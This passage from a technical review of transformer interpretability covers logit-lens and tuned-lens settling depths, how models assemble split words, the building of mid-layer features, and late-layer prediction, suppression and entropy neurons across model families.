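*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports that rare tokens converged later than common ones, in all five models it covers. The gap was similar under both lenses, with the tuned-lens gap between 0.73 and 1.25 times the logit-lens gap. The tuned lens was trained on random token sequences, which are a poor match for real text, but the logit lens needs no training, so this mismatch doesn't affect its result.

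The layer at which the final prediction first reaches the top rank also depends on its part of speech. In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" and "a" got there at around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives got there closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use less depth for easier predictions. But if "the" is the default guess at almost every position, it will be correct from the start whenever it happens to be the final prediction, so its early appearance doesn't show that the model needed only a few layers to predict it.

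This objection doesn't apply to factual answers of several tokens, such as "New York City" after "The Statue of Liberty is located in". For three-token answers in Pythia 6.9B, the first token emerged at around layer 27 of 32, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The second and third are easier because the model already has the preceding part of the answer in its input. One-token answers emerged at around layer 15. These figures cover only correct answers. For wrong answers, later tokens still tended to emerge at earlier layers, but the first token of a multi-token answer no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer.

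### Readable predictions that the model doesn't use

A lens shows that a prediction can be read out of a state, but not that the model uses it. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on making interpretability methods accessible to non-experts, notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10. The model may also rely on information that never appears as a top token. In the induction circuit, for example, the early head records at "Lovelace" that "Ada" came before it, which isn't a prediction of the next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the logit lens correlational because it doesn't test what role the decoded tokens play in the computation.

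Curth and colleagues tested Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on family stories that require combining ten relationships. The top token in the logit lens was correct up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the output, where it was often a blank to fill in. The researchers think this may be partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model was trained on. Even so, a good answer was readable for several layers before the model gave a different one.

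Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information that the lens reads. Belrose and colleagues searched the state at layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions that most affected the tuned lens. They then removed each direction by setting it to its average value and measured the change in the model's output. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that strongly affected the lens had more than a small effect on the model. In Pythia 160M, removing information also tended to shift the tuned lens's predictions and the model's output in similar ways, more so at later layers. The tuned lens therefore relies on features that the model uses, at least in these two small models.

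Gupta and colleagues tried a different intervention. They gave a model a multiple-choice question with the options A to D, and replaced its state at one layer with the state from a second task, in which the answer is "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with a letter if they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it later. The tuned lens had suggested such a transition, because the valid options first filled the top ranks at a particular layer and the model then chose among them. In three of the four models, that layer roughly matched the one at which the replacement began to change the answer. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where words that weren't valid options, such as "neutral", stayed in the top ranks for longer.

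The tuned lens may also perform some of the model's later computation itself. Suppose that an intermediate state represents "France" and "capital of", and that a later layer combines them into "Paris". If a linear map can approximate that step, training may build it into A_ℓ, since the lens is trained to match the final output. The lens would then show "Paris" before the model had computed it. The problem is limited because an affine map can't use information from other positions or carry out strongly nonlinear steps. Curth and colleagues still preferred the logit lens because they wanted to know how close a state was to a direct readout of the answer, not what it would become after further processing.

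The logit lens can place a prediction too late, because the state isn't yet in the right form, while the tuned lens can place it too early, because it has learned part of the remaining computation. This complicates comparisons between model sizes, because a larger model's tuned lens can learn much more. Each lens matrix contains about 0.6 million numbers for Pythia 160M, which has a width of 768, and about 26 million for Pythia 12B, which has a width of 5,120. If predictions seem to form earlier in the larger model, the difference could come partly from the lens.

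### Settling depth across model sizes

Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, is the largest model with a published curve among these studies. Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer and measured the KL divergence from the final prediction and the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five. Both measures began to converge near the middle of the stack, at about the depth where the updates start to strengthen the stream and skipping a layer stops having much effect on later ones. The lens results alone couldn't show that refinement starts there, because the first half might contain good predictions in a form the lens can't decode. But the layer-skipping experiment doesn't depend on any lens, so its agreement with the lens results makes a real change at mid-depth more likely. The sample was again small, by default ten math problems.

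To see whether larger models settle at the same relative depth as smaller ones, we would ideally compare many sizes from one family. Belrose and colleagues have the best set of models for this. They plot the perplexity of the logit lens and the tuned lens at each layer for the Pythia models and for GPT-NeoX-20B, which shares their architecture and training data. The tuned lens had lower perplexity throughout and varied less between models. But they don't give a settling depth for each size, and we can't work one out from perplexity alone because larger models finish with better predictions. If a small model ends at a perplexity of 20 and a large one at 10, the large model will reach 20 before its last layer. At that point it predicts as well as the small model does at its last layer, but it may still be far from its own final prediction.

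In 2024, Paulo and colleagues plotted similar curves against relative depth for Pythia and the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV, all trained on the same text. At every size they tested, Mamba had higher perplexity under the tuned lens than the other two models at the same relative depth. They suspect this is because Mamba uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which makes its earliest layers decode to the input tokens.

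GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for input and output, yet the 2020 post found that its readings stopped resembling the input after the first layer, so sharing the matrix can't be the whole explanation. Comparisons between the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5 still need caution, because only the 1.5B version shares the matrix.

Curth and colleagues provide the most direct comparison across model sizes. They used the logit lens on GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with between 120 million and 14 billion parameters. Each prompt was a story that ended just before a family word such as "daughter" or "uncle", and they added up the probabilities of all 14 possible family words at each layer. In every model, this total became very high around two-thirds of the way through the layers. The exact point was consistent within each model family but differed between families, with Phi-4 the earliest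 and the Qwen 2.5 models the latest.

This is good evidence against a late stage with a fixed number of layers. Two-thirds of the way up, the 12-layer GPT-2 has four layers left and the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B has about eleven. If the stage always took four layers, the family words would have become readable in the Llama model only at a relative depth of 0.88. However, the measurement shows when the model predicts the right kind of answer, not when it predicts the correct one. In most of the models, the probability of family words also dipped again in the last few layers, so the prediction had not fully settled two-thirds of the way up.

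Other results suggest that the relative depth is not quite constant. Hu and colleagues found that the logit-lens transition came at a slightly greater relative depth in larger Qwen 2.5 models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies both lenses to protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words, and reports that in many cases the small late refinements became clearer as the models grew. In the ProGen2 family, from the medium-sized version upward, the KL divergence stayed fairly level in the early layers and then declined gradually. This could be a change in how larger models work, or a pattern that is hard to see in models with few layers.

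Most of the variation in published settling depths has little to do with size, as the table shows.

| Source | Model | Lens | Event | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Tuned | A determiner first ranks top | 0.16 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Tuned | First token of a three-token fact emerges | 0.84 |
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Logit | Convergence begins | About 0.5 |
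| Curth and colleagues | Models up to 14B | Logit | Family words become likely | About 0.67 |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Five models | Logit | Output distribution converges | 0.61–0.90 |

The first two rows come from the same model and lens, yet they are further apart than any other pair. Comparisons between model sizes are therefore meaningful only if the text, lens and event are the same. A test set with slightly more rare words could produce a larger shift than doubling the number of layers.

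Even a carefully matched comparison of lens readings would not show whether all stages stretch in proportion to depth or only the middle ones grow. Suppose that predictions become readable two-thirds of the way up a 28-layer model, just before layer 19. In a 48-layer model, they would become readable at layer 32 if all stages stretched proportionally, or at about layer 33 if both models had four fixed layers at each end and only the middle grew. Lens readings can rule out the possibility that predictions become readable a fixed number of layers from the input or the output, but they can't detect a difference of one layer.

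## Early and middle layers: assembling words and building features

Lenses show when a prediction becomes readable, but they reveal much less about what earlier layers do. Lad and colleagues tried to fill this gap with their four-stage proposal. They had found that models tolerate losing most middle layers but not the first, and they looked for other measurements that change with depth. Several of these come from probes, small classifiers trained to detect some property of the text from a model's internal states.

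| Stage | Function | Observable signature |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into representations of whole words and names | Deleting or swapping layers does severe damage |
| 2. Feature engineering | Build features of a token's meaning from its context | Probes become more accurate, but the readable prediction hardly improves |
| 3. Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into plausible next tokens, with many components contributing at once | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear, and the readable prediction approaches the final one |
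| 4. Residual sharpening | Remove features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that lower scores outnumber those that raise them |

The name of the first stage, "de-tokenization", appeared earlier in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained models with an activation function meant to make single MLP neurons easier to interpret, then examined neurons in models with 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They used the name for a pattern in early neurons. One responded to "ing" only as the end of "Trending", which the tokenizer had split in two, and three others responded to the word "die", each in a different language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans). Neurons in the middle layers were more abstract, such as one that responded to numbers only when they counted people. Late neurons often did the reverse of the early ones, helping to spell out a word like "stragglers"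 token by token, which the researchers called "re-tokenization". They described all of these findings as very preliminary.

The four-stage proposal has changed since 2024. The first version drew on 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families and called the stages universal. The revised version adds Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models, for a total of 16. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, drops the word "universal" and renames the fourth stage "residual calibration".

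In the first version, a shift from attention-heavy to MLP-heavy computation marked the start of the third stage, while the revision lists attention-heavy computation under the first stage instead. The revised placement fits the measurements better, because the ratio of the length of each layer's attention output to the length of its MLP output is higher in the first few layers. But if the same shift can mark either the middle of the stack or the end of the first few layers, it doesn't help much in finding either boundary.

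Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that more than one stage can take place at the same depth. They also note that the stages describe averages over many tokens, and a particular kind of token may go through them differently. This second caveat matters a lot when comparing models. Suppose half of all tokens finish a stage at layer 4 and the other half at layer 12. The average would put the boundary at layer 8, even though no token finishes the stage there, and a different mix of text would move the boundary.

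### How fragments become a word

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that none of these pieces means "north" or "east", so the model has to recognize the whole sequence.

A model that receives "northeastern" as the four pieces "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" can recognize the word only at "astern", because only the state there can draw on all four. Recognition takes at least two steps. First, attention copies information about "n", "ort" and "he" into the state at "astern". An MLP that receives the combined state can then add features of the whole word, such as that it refers to a direction.

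Lad and colleagues found attention heads that seem to perform the first step. They compared 16-token texts that ended in a four-token word with 16-token texts that didn't. In layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers, head 5 moved information from the earlier pieces of the word to its last token. It attended most strongly to the first piece and less to those nearer the last token, a pattern absent from the comparison texts. Other researchers had already called such heads "subword joiners" or "subjoiners". Lad and colleagues report that mechanisms of this kind are denser in the first half of the models. That half extends well beyond the first few layers, so the heads alone don't show where detokenization ends.

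Lad and colleagues also argue that the first layer is more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer, because the first MLP depends only on the current token. This is true of Pythia, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so one could compute the first MLP's output once for every vocabulary entry and store it in a table. It isn't true of GPT-2, Llama or Qwen, where the first MLP receives the result of the first attention step and can already respond to a combination of tokens. An MLP can therefore first recognize a split word in layer 1 of those models, but only in layer 2 of a Pythia model. This alone could explain a one-layer difference between families in the length of the first stage.

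### Evidence for early assembly

If the early layers mostly combine neighboring tokens, their attention should be concentrated nearby. Lad and colleagues measured the share of attention that goes to the previous five positions and found that it was largest in the early layers and declined with depth.

Csordás and colleagues object that a decline in local attention may only mean that later layers use a wider context. A model could combine tokens into words, words into phrases and phrases into sentences, using the same kind of operation over growing distances. Local attention would then decline without one stage ending and a different one beginning. To show that a separate stage ends, we need evidence that the model stops assembling words.

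In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) compared the last tokens of split words with words that consist of one token. They measured how much attention each gave to the tokens just before it, which are pieces of the same word for a split word but belong to other words for a one-token word. The last tokens of split words attended to these preceding tokens more than one-token words did in layers 1 and 2, and less in later layers. Attention was measured over the same short distance for both groups, so a general widening of context can't explain the reversal. The model seems to collect the pieces quickly and make little use of them afterwards.

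They also tested when Llama 2 7B distinguishes words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four pieces, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces while keeping typical word beginnings and endings in place. A simple classifier labeled each item by comparing its last-token state with the four most similar examples. It did little better than guessing in the first few layers. Accuracy rose between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% at layer 13 of 32. The classifier reached only 61% when it used the second-to-last token of longer words, so the result depends on having the complete word, not just on pieces that often occur together.

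Kaplan and colleagues used two methods to identify particular words from the model's hidden states, a harder task than telling words from nonwords. In the first, they artificially split ordinary one-token words, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the state at "ts" was closer to the embedding of "cats" than to any other embedding. This began to work well at layer 8 and succeeded for more than 80% of words at layer 15. In the second, for words that have no embedding of their own, they inserted the state at the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B wrote out the correct word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. The success rate declined with states from later layers.

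The two peaks are about eight layers apart in the same model. The methods use different words and different standards. The first requires the state to resemble an input embedding, while the second only requires the model to be able to use the state. The layer where a word appears to form therefore depends on the test, much as settling depth depends on the lens. About 23% of the naturally split words did not come out correctly from any layer. The model may not represent these words as units, or it may represent them in a form that the repetition prompt can't recover.

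The MLPs seem to perform the second step. For 85% of the words they evaluated, Kaplan and colleagues found that an MLP update promoted the concept of the whole word before the word appeared in the residual stream. Even when they misspelled words by swapping, deleting or adding a letter, the state at the last token matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

Feucht and colleagues studied what happens to the pieces of a word or name by training linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and its neighbors from a single hidden state. The probes did this well at most positions, but at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. Accuracy also dropped at the last token of split words in Wikipedia articles, but not at earlier positions within a name. Feucht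 and colleagues interpret this "erasure" as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole.

Erasure of this kind may account for some of the negative cosines in the first half of Llama, which Csordás and colleagues also read as the removal of features. But a probe can fail even when the information is still there. The researchers trained the probes on tokens in general, so a model that kept the pieces of a name in an unusual form would produce the same drop. They also kept only prompts that the models answered correctly, so the results cover only names that the models know well.

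The amount of assembly also depends on the tokenizer. Feucht and colleagues used erasure to list the sequences that each model seems to treat as units. For Llama 2, 44.9% of the sequences found in Wikipedia text were split words or names. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times larger, the share was only 5%, and many of the other sequences were expressions such as "gold medalists". Both lists missed the great majority of split words and names, so the percentages are rough. But a larger vocabulary leaves fewer words to assemble, and anyone comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3 could easily mistake this for an effect of size.

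Most of this evidence comes from texts and components that researchers selected. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues make this point about earlier work on this stage in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, and they analyze the models' weights without running the models on any input.

### Features that are not yet predictions

After a model assembles a word, it must still determine what the word means in its sentence. The Word-in-Context task tests whether a model can identify if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "She opened an account at the bank" and "They fished from the bank".

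In their revised appendix, Lad and colleagues report that probe accuracy on this task rose gradually with depth, peaked around the middle layers and then declined, in every model family and size they tested. In the first half of the layers, the prediction read by the logit lens moved little toward the final output, and its entropy stayed high. Lad and colleagues conclude that these layers build features without yet using them to choose the next token.

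How much this shows depends on what a linear probe can detect. Such a probe computes

    score = w · x + b

where x is a vector of numbers from the model, and w and b are learned from labeled examples. It answers "same meaning" if the score is above zero. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the numbers separates the two answers. It doesn't mean that the model computes such a sum or uses the result.

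Rising accuracy doesn't always mean that a layer has added information, either. Suppose a state contains two numbers, and some property holds whenever both have the same sign. A linear probe would miss this property, because no weighted sum of the numbers can detect it. If an MLP then wrote their product into the stream, the probe would succeed, because the product is positive exactly when the signs match. An MLP can make information about the text easier to read, but it can't add any that the state at its position didn't already contain, since only attention moves information between positions. Similarly, the decline after the middle layers may mean that later layers store the word's meaning in a form that is harder for the probe to read, not that they discard it.

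*Evolution of LLM Stages*, an informal project page by Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues, reports that probes could read the answer to a question from the early layers of larger models, but only after about the halfway point in smaller ones. When the researchers intervened on the layers, they found that the model used the answer seven to nine layers after the probe could read it. The probe results alone may therefore make larger models seem to finish the second stage earlier than they do. As with the tuned lens, a larger model's wider states also give the probe more weights to fit, which may explain some of the earlier detection.

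Lad and colleagues' argument also depends on the claim that the prediction hardly improves in these layers, and their evidence for this relies on the logit lens. In GPT-Neo, a change that looked sudden under that lens looked gradual under the tuned lens, so some of the apparent separation between building features and forming predictions could result from the choice of lens. Running both lenses and the Word-in-Context probe on the same models would show how much of the separation remains.

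The geometry of the middle layers' states is separate evidence that these layers do something distinctive. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarizes work by Emily Cheng and colleagues on intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of states varies. In five models whose states contain 4,096 numbers each, the intrinsic dimension was only on the order of ten and peaked in the middle layers. Around this peak, probes recovered surface features of the text less easily and syntactic and semantic properties more easily. The peak didn't appear in untrained models or with random text, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. It also came earlier in better models, which suggests that this phase doesn't start at a fixed relative depth, even in models of similar size.

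### A fixed number of layers or a fixed share

Detokenization should arguably take a fixed number of layers, because the tokenizer determines how many pieces a word has, regardless of the model's depth. Collecting the pieces takes one attention step, and recognizing the word takes an MLP step. But a deeper model has more layers available, and weight decay may lead it to spread recognition over more of them than necessary.

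The published experiments can't settle this, because Kaplan and colleagues, like Feucht and colleagues, studied only models with 32 layers. Feucht and colleagues list larger Llama models as untested. The two possibilities lead to very different predictions for the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. The table applies each one to Kaplan and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B.

| Event | Layer in the 32-layer model | Layer in an 80-layer model, fixed number | Layer in an 80-layer model, fixed share |
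|---|---|---|---|
| Last token attends more than usual to its word's pieces | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3–5 |
| Model can best repeat the word from its state | 5–7 | 5–7 | 13–18 |
| Classifier best separates words from nonwords | 13 | 13 | 33 |

Repeating the word-repetition experiment on the 80-layer model would distinguish the two predictions, since their ranges don't overlap. Testing the GPT-2 family would take less compute. If assembly takes four layers in every model, it ends at a relative depth of 0.33 in the 12-layer version and 0.08 in the 48-layer version.

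Csordás and colleagues' result for Qwen 3 32B is hard to reconcile with either possibility. If the model combined no information from earlier tokens before about layer 40, it couldn't assemble words until more than halfway through its 64 layers. More likely, assembly affects only a small part of each update, or only some tokens, so it doesn't show up in measurements of whole layers.

The evidence on feature engineering is better, and it suggests that this stage ends at a fixed fraction of a model's depth. Lad and colleagues swapped adjacent layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL and compared what the layers then wrote to the stream with their normal output. In both models, the similarities changed markedly about halfway through, which they interpret as the boundary between feature engineering and the third stage. The boundary is near layer 12 of 24 in Pythia 1.4B and layer 24 of 48 in GPT-2 XL.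 The models have almost the same number of parameters, so overall size is unlikely to explain the difference, though they also differ in training data, use of dropout and the arrangement of attention and MLP. The Word-in-Context results also support a fixed fraction, because their peak stays around the middle in models of different depths rather than at a fixed number of layers from the input.

Gandikota and colleagues found something similar for factual knowledge. They located the layers that matter for a fact with causal tracing, which disturbs the input and checks which internal states restore the answer. These layers were at almost the same relative depth in models of every size. The researchers then blocked attention between the subject of a question and its final token, one layer at a time. Accuracy fell most when the blocked layer was between 40% and 70% of the way through the stack,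 again at all sizes. That would be roughly layers 6 to 11 in a 16-layer model and 13 to 22 in a 32-layer model. The page gives few details about the number of prompts or how much they varied, so these results are suggestive at best.

If detokenization takes a fixed number of layers and feature engineering always ends at the halfway point, feature engineering must grow faster than the model. With four layers of detokenization, a 24-layer model would have eight layers for building features and a 48-layer model would have 20, two and a half times as many. If both stages instead kept the same share of the layers, the number would only double, from eight to 16.

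It is less clear what the extra middle layers in a deeper model would do. Elhage and colleagues noticed that a neuron in a small model sometimes seemed to split into several more specific ones in a larger model. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal text became separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters. In their 64-layer model, people who briefly inspected neurons could suggest a clear interpretation for only 42% of them, compared with about 60% in the smaller models. The researchers had the impression that the deepest model represented more sophisticated concepts, but they also considered that their activation function might work less well at that size. Neither observation separates the effects of depth and width, because a wider layer has more neurons to divide among specific features.

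## Late layers: forming and sharpening the prediction

If the first half of a model mostly builds features, the later layers must turn them into token scores. Lad and colleagues attribute much of this work to two kinds of MLP neuron. Prediction neurons raise the scores of plausible tokens, while suppression neurons, which are most common in the last few layers, reduce token scores.

### How one neuron changes token scores

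An MLP neuron computes one number, its activation, from the state at its position. It multiplies a fixed vector of output weights, w_out, by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. Because the unembedding matrix W_U later turns the stream into scores, we can estimate the neuron's direct effect on every token at once:

    change in scores ≈ activation × (w_out × W_U)

The estimate ignores the final normalization. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and w_out is (0.5, 0). If the unembedding vector for "1970" is (4, 1), its dot product with w_out is 2. If the vector for "the" is (0, 3), the dot product is 0. With an activation of 1.5, the neuron adds 1.5 × 2 = 3 to the score of "1970" and doesn't change the score of "the".

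Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, classified neurons by how these products are distributed over the whole vocabulary. For products x with mean m and standard deviation s, they used

    skew     = average of ((x − m) / s)³
    kurtosis = average of ((x − m) / s)⁴

A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. High kurtosis means the neuron affects a few tokens much more than the rest, and the sign of the skew shows whether it raises or lowers their scores. The table gives the values for three invented neurons and a vocabulary of 20 tokens.

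| Neuron | Effect on the 20 tokens | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +2 for one token, 0 for the others | 4.1 | 18.1 |
| Suppression | −2 for one token, 0 for the others | −4.1 | 18.1 |
| Partition | +2 for ten tokens, −2 for the other ten | 0 | 1 |

In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a prediction neuron for whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and a suppression neuron for tokens containing an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron raised the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowered the scores of all others.

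The method misses any effect a neuron has through later layers. It also has the same weakness as the logit lens. If an early layer encodes "1970" in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode, a neuron that strengthens that encoding won't count as a prediction neuron.

In newer models, it is uncertain even whether a neuron raises or lowers a token's score. GPT-2 and Pythia use an activation function that never falls far below zero, so a neuron that raises a score when active can barely lower it. Llama and Qwen use gated neurons, which multiply two values computed from the state. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that these neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations. The same neuron can therefore raise a token's score in one context and lower it in another, and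 the skew of its weights doesn't show which it does more often.

### Where the two kinds of neuron appear

Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting weights. In all five, prediction neurons became more common after about the halfway point of the layers, and suppression neurons increased sharply at the very end. The pattern was largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2's use of the same matrix for embedding and unembedding can't explain the pattern, because Pythia uses two separate matrices.

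Lad and colleagues extended the count to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint, peaked at about 85% of depth and then declined. Suppression neurons were densest in the final layers of every model. As prediction neurons became more common, the logit-lens prediction moved faster toward the final output.

The lens's predictions improve at about the same depth as prediction neurons appear, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both measurements use the unembedding matrix. If the residual stream shifts at mid-depth into a form that this matrix can decode, the lens will predict better and the neurons that write in this form will begin to look like prediction neurons, even if attention contributes most to the prediction.

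In all 11 models, the length of the MLPs' output grew with depth and peaked in the final layers. Some growth is needed just to keep up with the residual stream, which also lengthens. But Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B the updates also grow relative to the stream in the late layers, which shows that the final layers of that model change the state more. GPT-2 differs in that its attention output grows relative to its MLP output in the last layer. Lad and colleagues suspect that this is an effect of its shared embedding matrix.

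The density of these neurons differs greatly between model families. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons. According to Lad and colleagues, this is five to eight times the density in GPT-2 and three to seven times the density in Pythia. If these ratios apply to prediction neurons, the density is about 2–3% in GPT-2 and 2–5% in Pythia. But they also write that GPT-2 has more prediction neurons than Pythia, which is hard to reconcile with the ratios, so it is unclear which of the two families has the higher density.

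Training data is the most likely reason Phi stands out. Depth can't explain it, because GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 1.4B and Phi-1.5 all have 24 layers. Size can't explain it either, because Pythia 1.4B and Phi-1.5 have almost the same number of parameters. The text used for testing can't be responsible, because the classification depends only on the weights. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models, although it matches Phi-1.5 in depth and size. The main difference between the two is their training data, since Microsoft trained Phi-1 mostly on Python code and added synthetic textbook-style prose for Phi-1.5. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models.

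### Combining neurons that predict "-ing"

"Ensembling" implies that many neurons make partly independent predictions and that the combined prediction is better than any single one. Suppose three voters are each right 70% of the time. Their majority vote is right 78% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 70% if they always make the same mistakes.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed ensembling after noticing that a suppression neuron, which lowers the scores of years, was active far more often when the next token was a year. They suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain. These neurons and several prediction neurons for years could together give a more reliable estimate of how likely a year is.

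Lad and colleagues tested the idea on words ending in "-ing". They collected texts with 24 tokens of context, half of which continued with the token "ing". They recorded the activations of 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons just before that final token, and trained linear probes to tell the two halves apart. Some probes used a single neuron, and others used a group of the most accurate neurons. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons, which fits the observation about years. These probes did about as well as the model. Every group did better than any single neuron, and groups of prediction neurons also did better than the model.

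The first comparison shows little, because a probe with more neurons as input can give the less useful ones zero weight. Showing that these neurons form an ensemble would require comparing them with equally large groups of other neurons from the same layers and checking whether their errors fall on different examples.

The comparison with the model isn't quite fair either. The probe is trained to answer a single yes-or-no question, while the model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens. If the correct token is "ing" and the model gives it a probability of 0.4 but gives "ed" 0.45, the model gets the example wrong, even though it gave "ing" a far higher probability than usual. In favor of ensembling, the model does add the outputs of these neurons together, which is something like the probe's weighted sum. The experiment is consistent with ensembling, but it doesn't show that the model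 depends on it.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked neurons that respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. It reports that those in the last two layers were the most likely to keep doing so as training continued, but that removing neurons from early layers seemed to affect the output most. We would expect this if late neurons worked as an ensemble and could compensate for each other's removal, but we would also expect it without an ensemble, because damage to an early layer spreads through all the layers after it.

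### Repeating blocks of late layers

If late layers sharpen the prediction, running them again might sharpen it further. In the revised version of their paper, Lad and colleagues repeated blocks of five layers at different depths. Repeating late blocks lowered the entropy of the output, which is consistent with this idea.

A prediction can get worse even as its entropy falls. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is an entropy of 1.30 bits. Doubling all the scores changes the probabilities to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 and lowers the entropy to 0.86 bits, but keeps the tokens in the same order. If the second token is correct, its probability falls by about a third and the model's loss rises. A repeated block could have this effect by adding the same evidence twice.

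Benchmark results are more informative. Lad and colleagues report that scores rose when they repeated blocks at 80–90% of depth, although they show this only for Qwen on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The location is approximate, because a five-layer block spans more than a tenth of any model with fewer than 50 layers, but it is closer to where prediction neurons peak in the other model families than to the last few layers, where suppression neurons dominate. If the gain is real, it supports ensembling more than sharpening, since repeating the block would be like counting more votes. However, a gain on a single benchmark could be due to chance, and repeating a block had mixed results in Jastrzębski and colleagues' ResNet.

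### How the last layers set confidence

The last layers don't always narrow the prediction. Lad and colleagues found that in some Pythia models, the entropy of the logit-lens prediction rose again in the final layers. Suppression neurons could cause either change, because lowering the scores of unlikely tokens narrows the distribution, while lowering the score of the most likely token spreads it out.

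Some neurons in the final layer change the model's confidence without favoring any token. Gurnee and colleagues found one in GPT-2 Medium, which they called an entropy neuron. Its output weights had almost no direct effect on the token scores, yet its weights were among the largest in the model, and weight decay would probably have shrunk them if the neuron had no function. When they artificially increased its activation, the entropy of the output rose a lot while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed.

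Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how entropy neurons work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. A few directions in the stream (about a dozen of the 768 in the smallest GPT-2) have almost no direct effect on the unembedding matrix's output, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. This makes the stream vector longer, so the final normalization scales the whole vector down, including the parts that do affect the output directly.

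For example, suppose a stream has three numbers, where the first two are the scores of two tokens and the unembedding matrix ignores the third. If the final normalization rescales every vector to length 5, the state (4, 3, 0) stays the same, and the first token gets a probability of 0.73. If an entropy neuron then adds 12 to the third number, the vector becomes (4, 3, 12), which has a length of 13, so normalization shrinks it to about (1.54, 1.15, 4.62). The first token still has the higher score, but its probability drops to 0.60.

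To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its average and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the measurement with the scale of the final normalization held fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the smallest GPT-2, but it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss. The change of scale explained about 80% of that effect in the smallest GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Training with dropout may account for some of this variation. In their comparison of two versions of Pythia 160M, the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced set of ignored directions.

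These neurons often make the model less confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 model passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. In the second half, the model can use induction circuits to copy each token from the first, and it becomes very confident. When the researchers stopped one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. Disabling the main induction head lowered that neuron's activation, so the neuron appears to respond to the copying. On ordinary text, the neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

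They also found neurons that move the output toward or away from each token's overall frequency. When a model is uncertain, its output tends to resemble these frequencies, much as the tuned lens shows common words in early layers. One such neuron in the last layer of Pythia 410M brought the output closer to the true frequencies by lowering the scores of common tokens, apparently because the model would otherwise have predicted those tokens too often.

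Entropy neurons need a normalization step that rescales the stream, so removing this step should disable them. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirms this in GPT-2 Medium. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to work without normalization, the three strongest entropy neurons had no effect. The model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first value as 0.0019, but gives its confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020.) The loss of these neurons may explain the rise, although removing normalization also changes the rest of the model.

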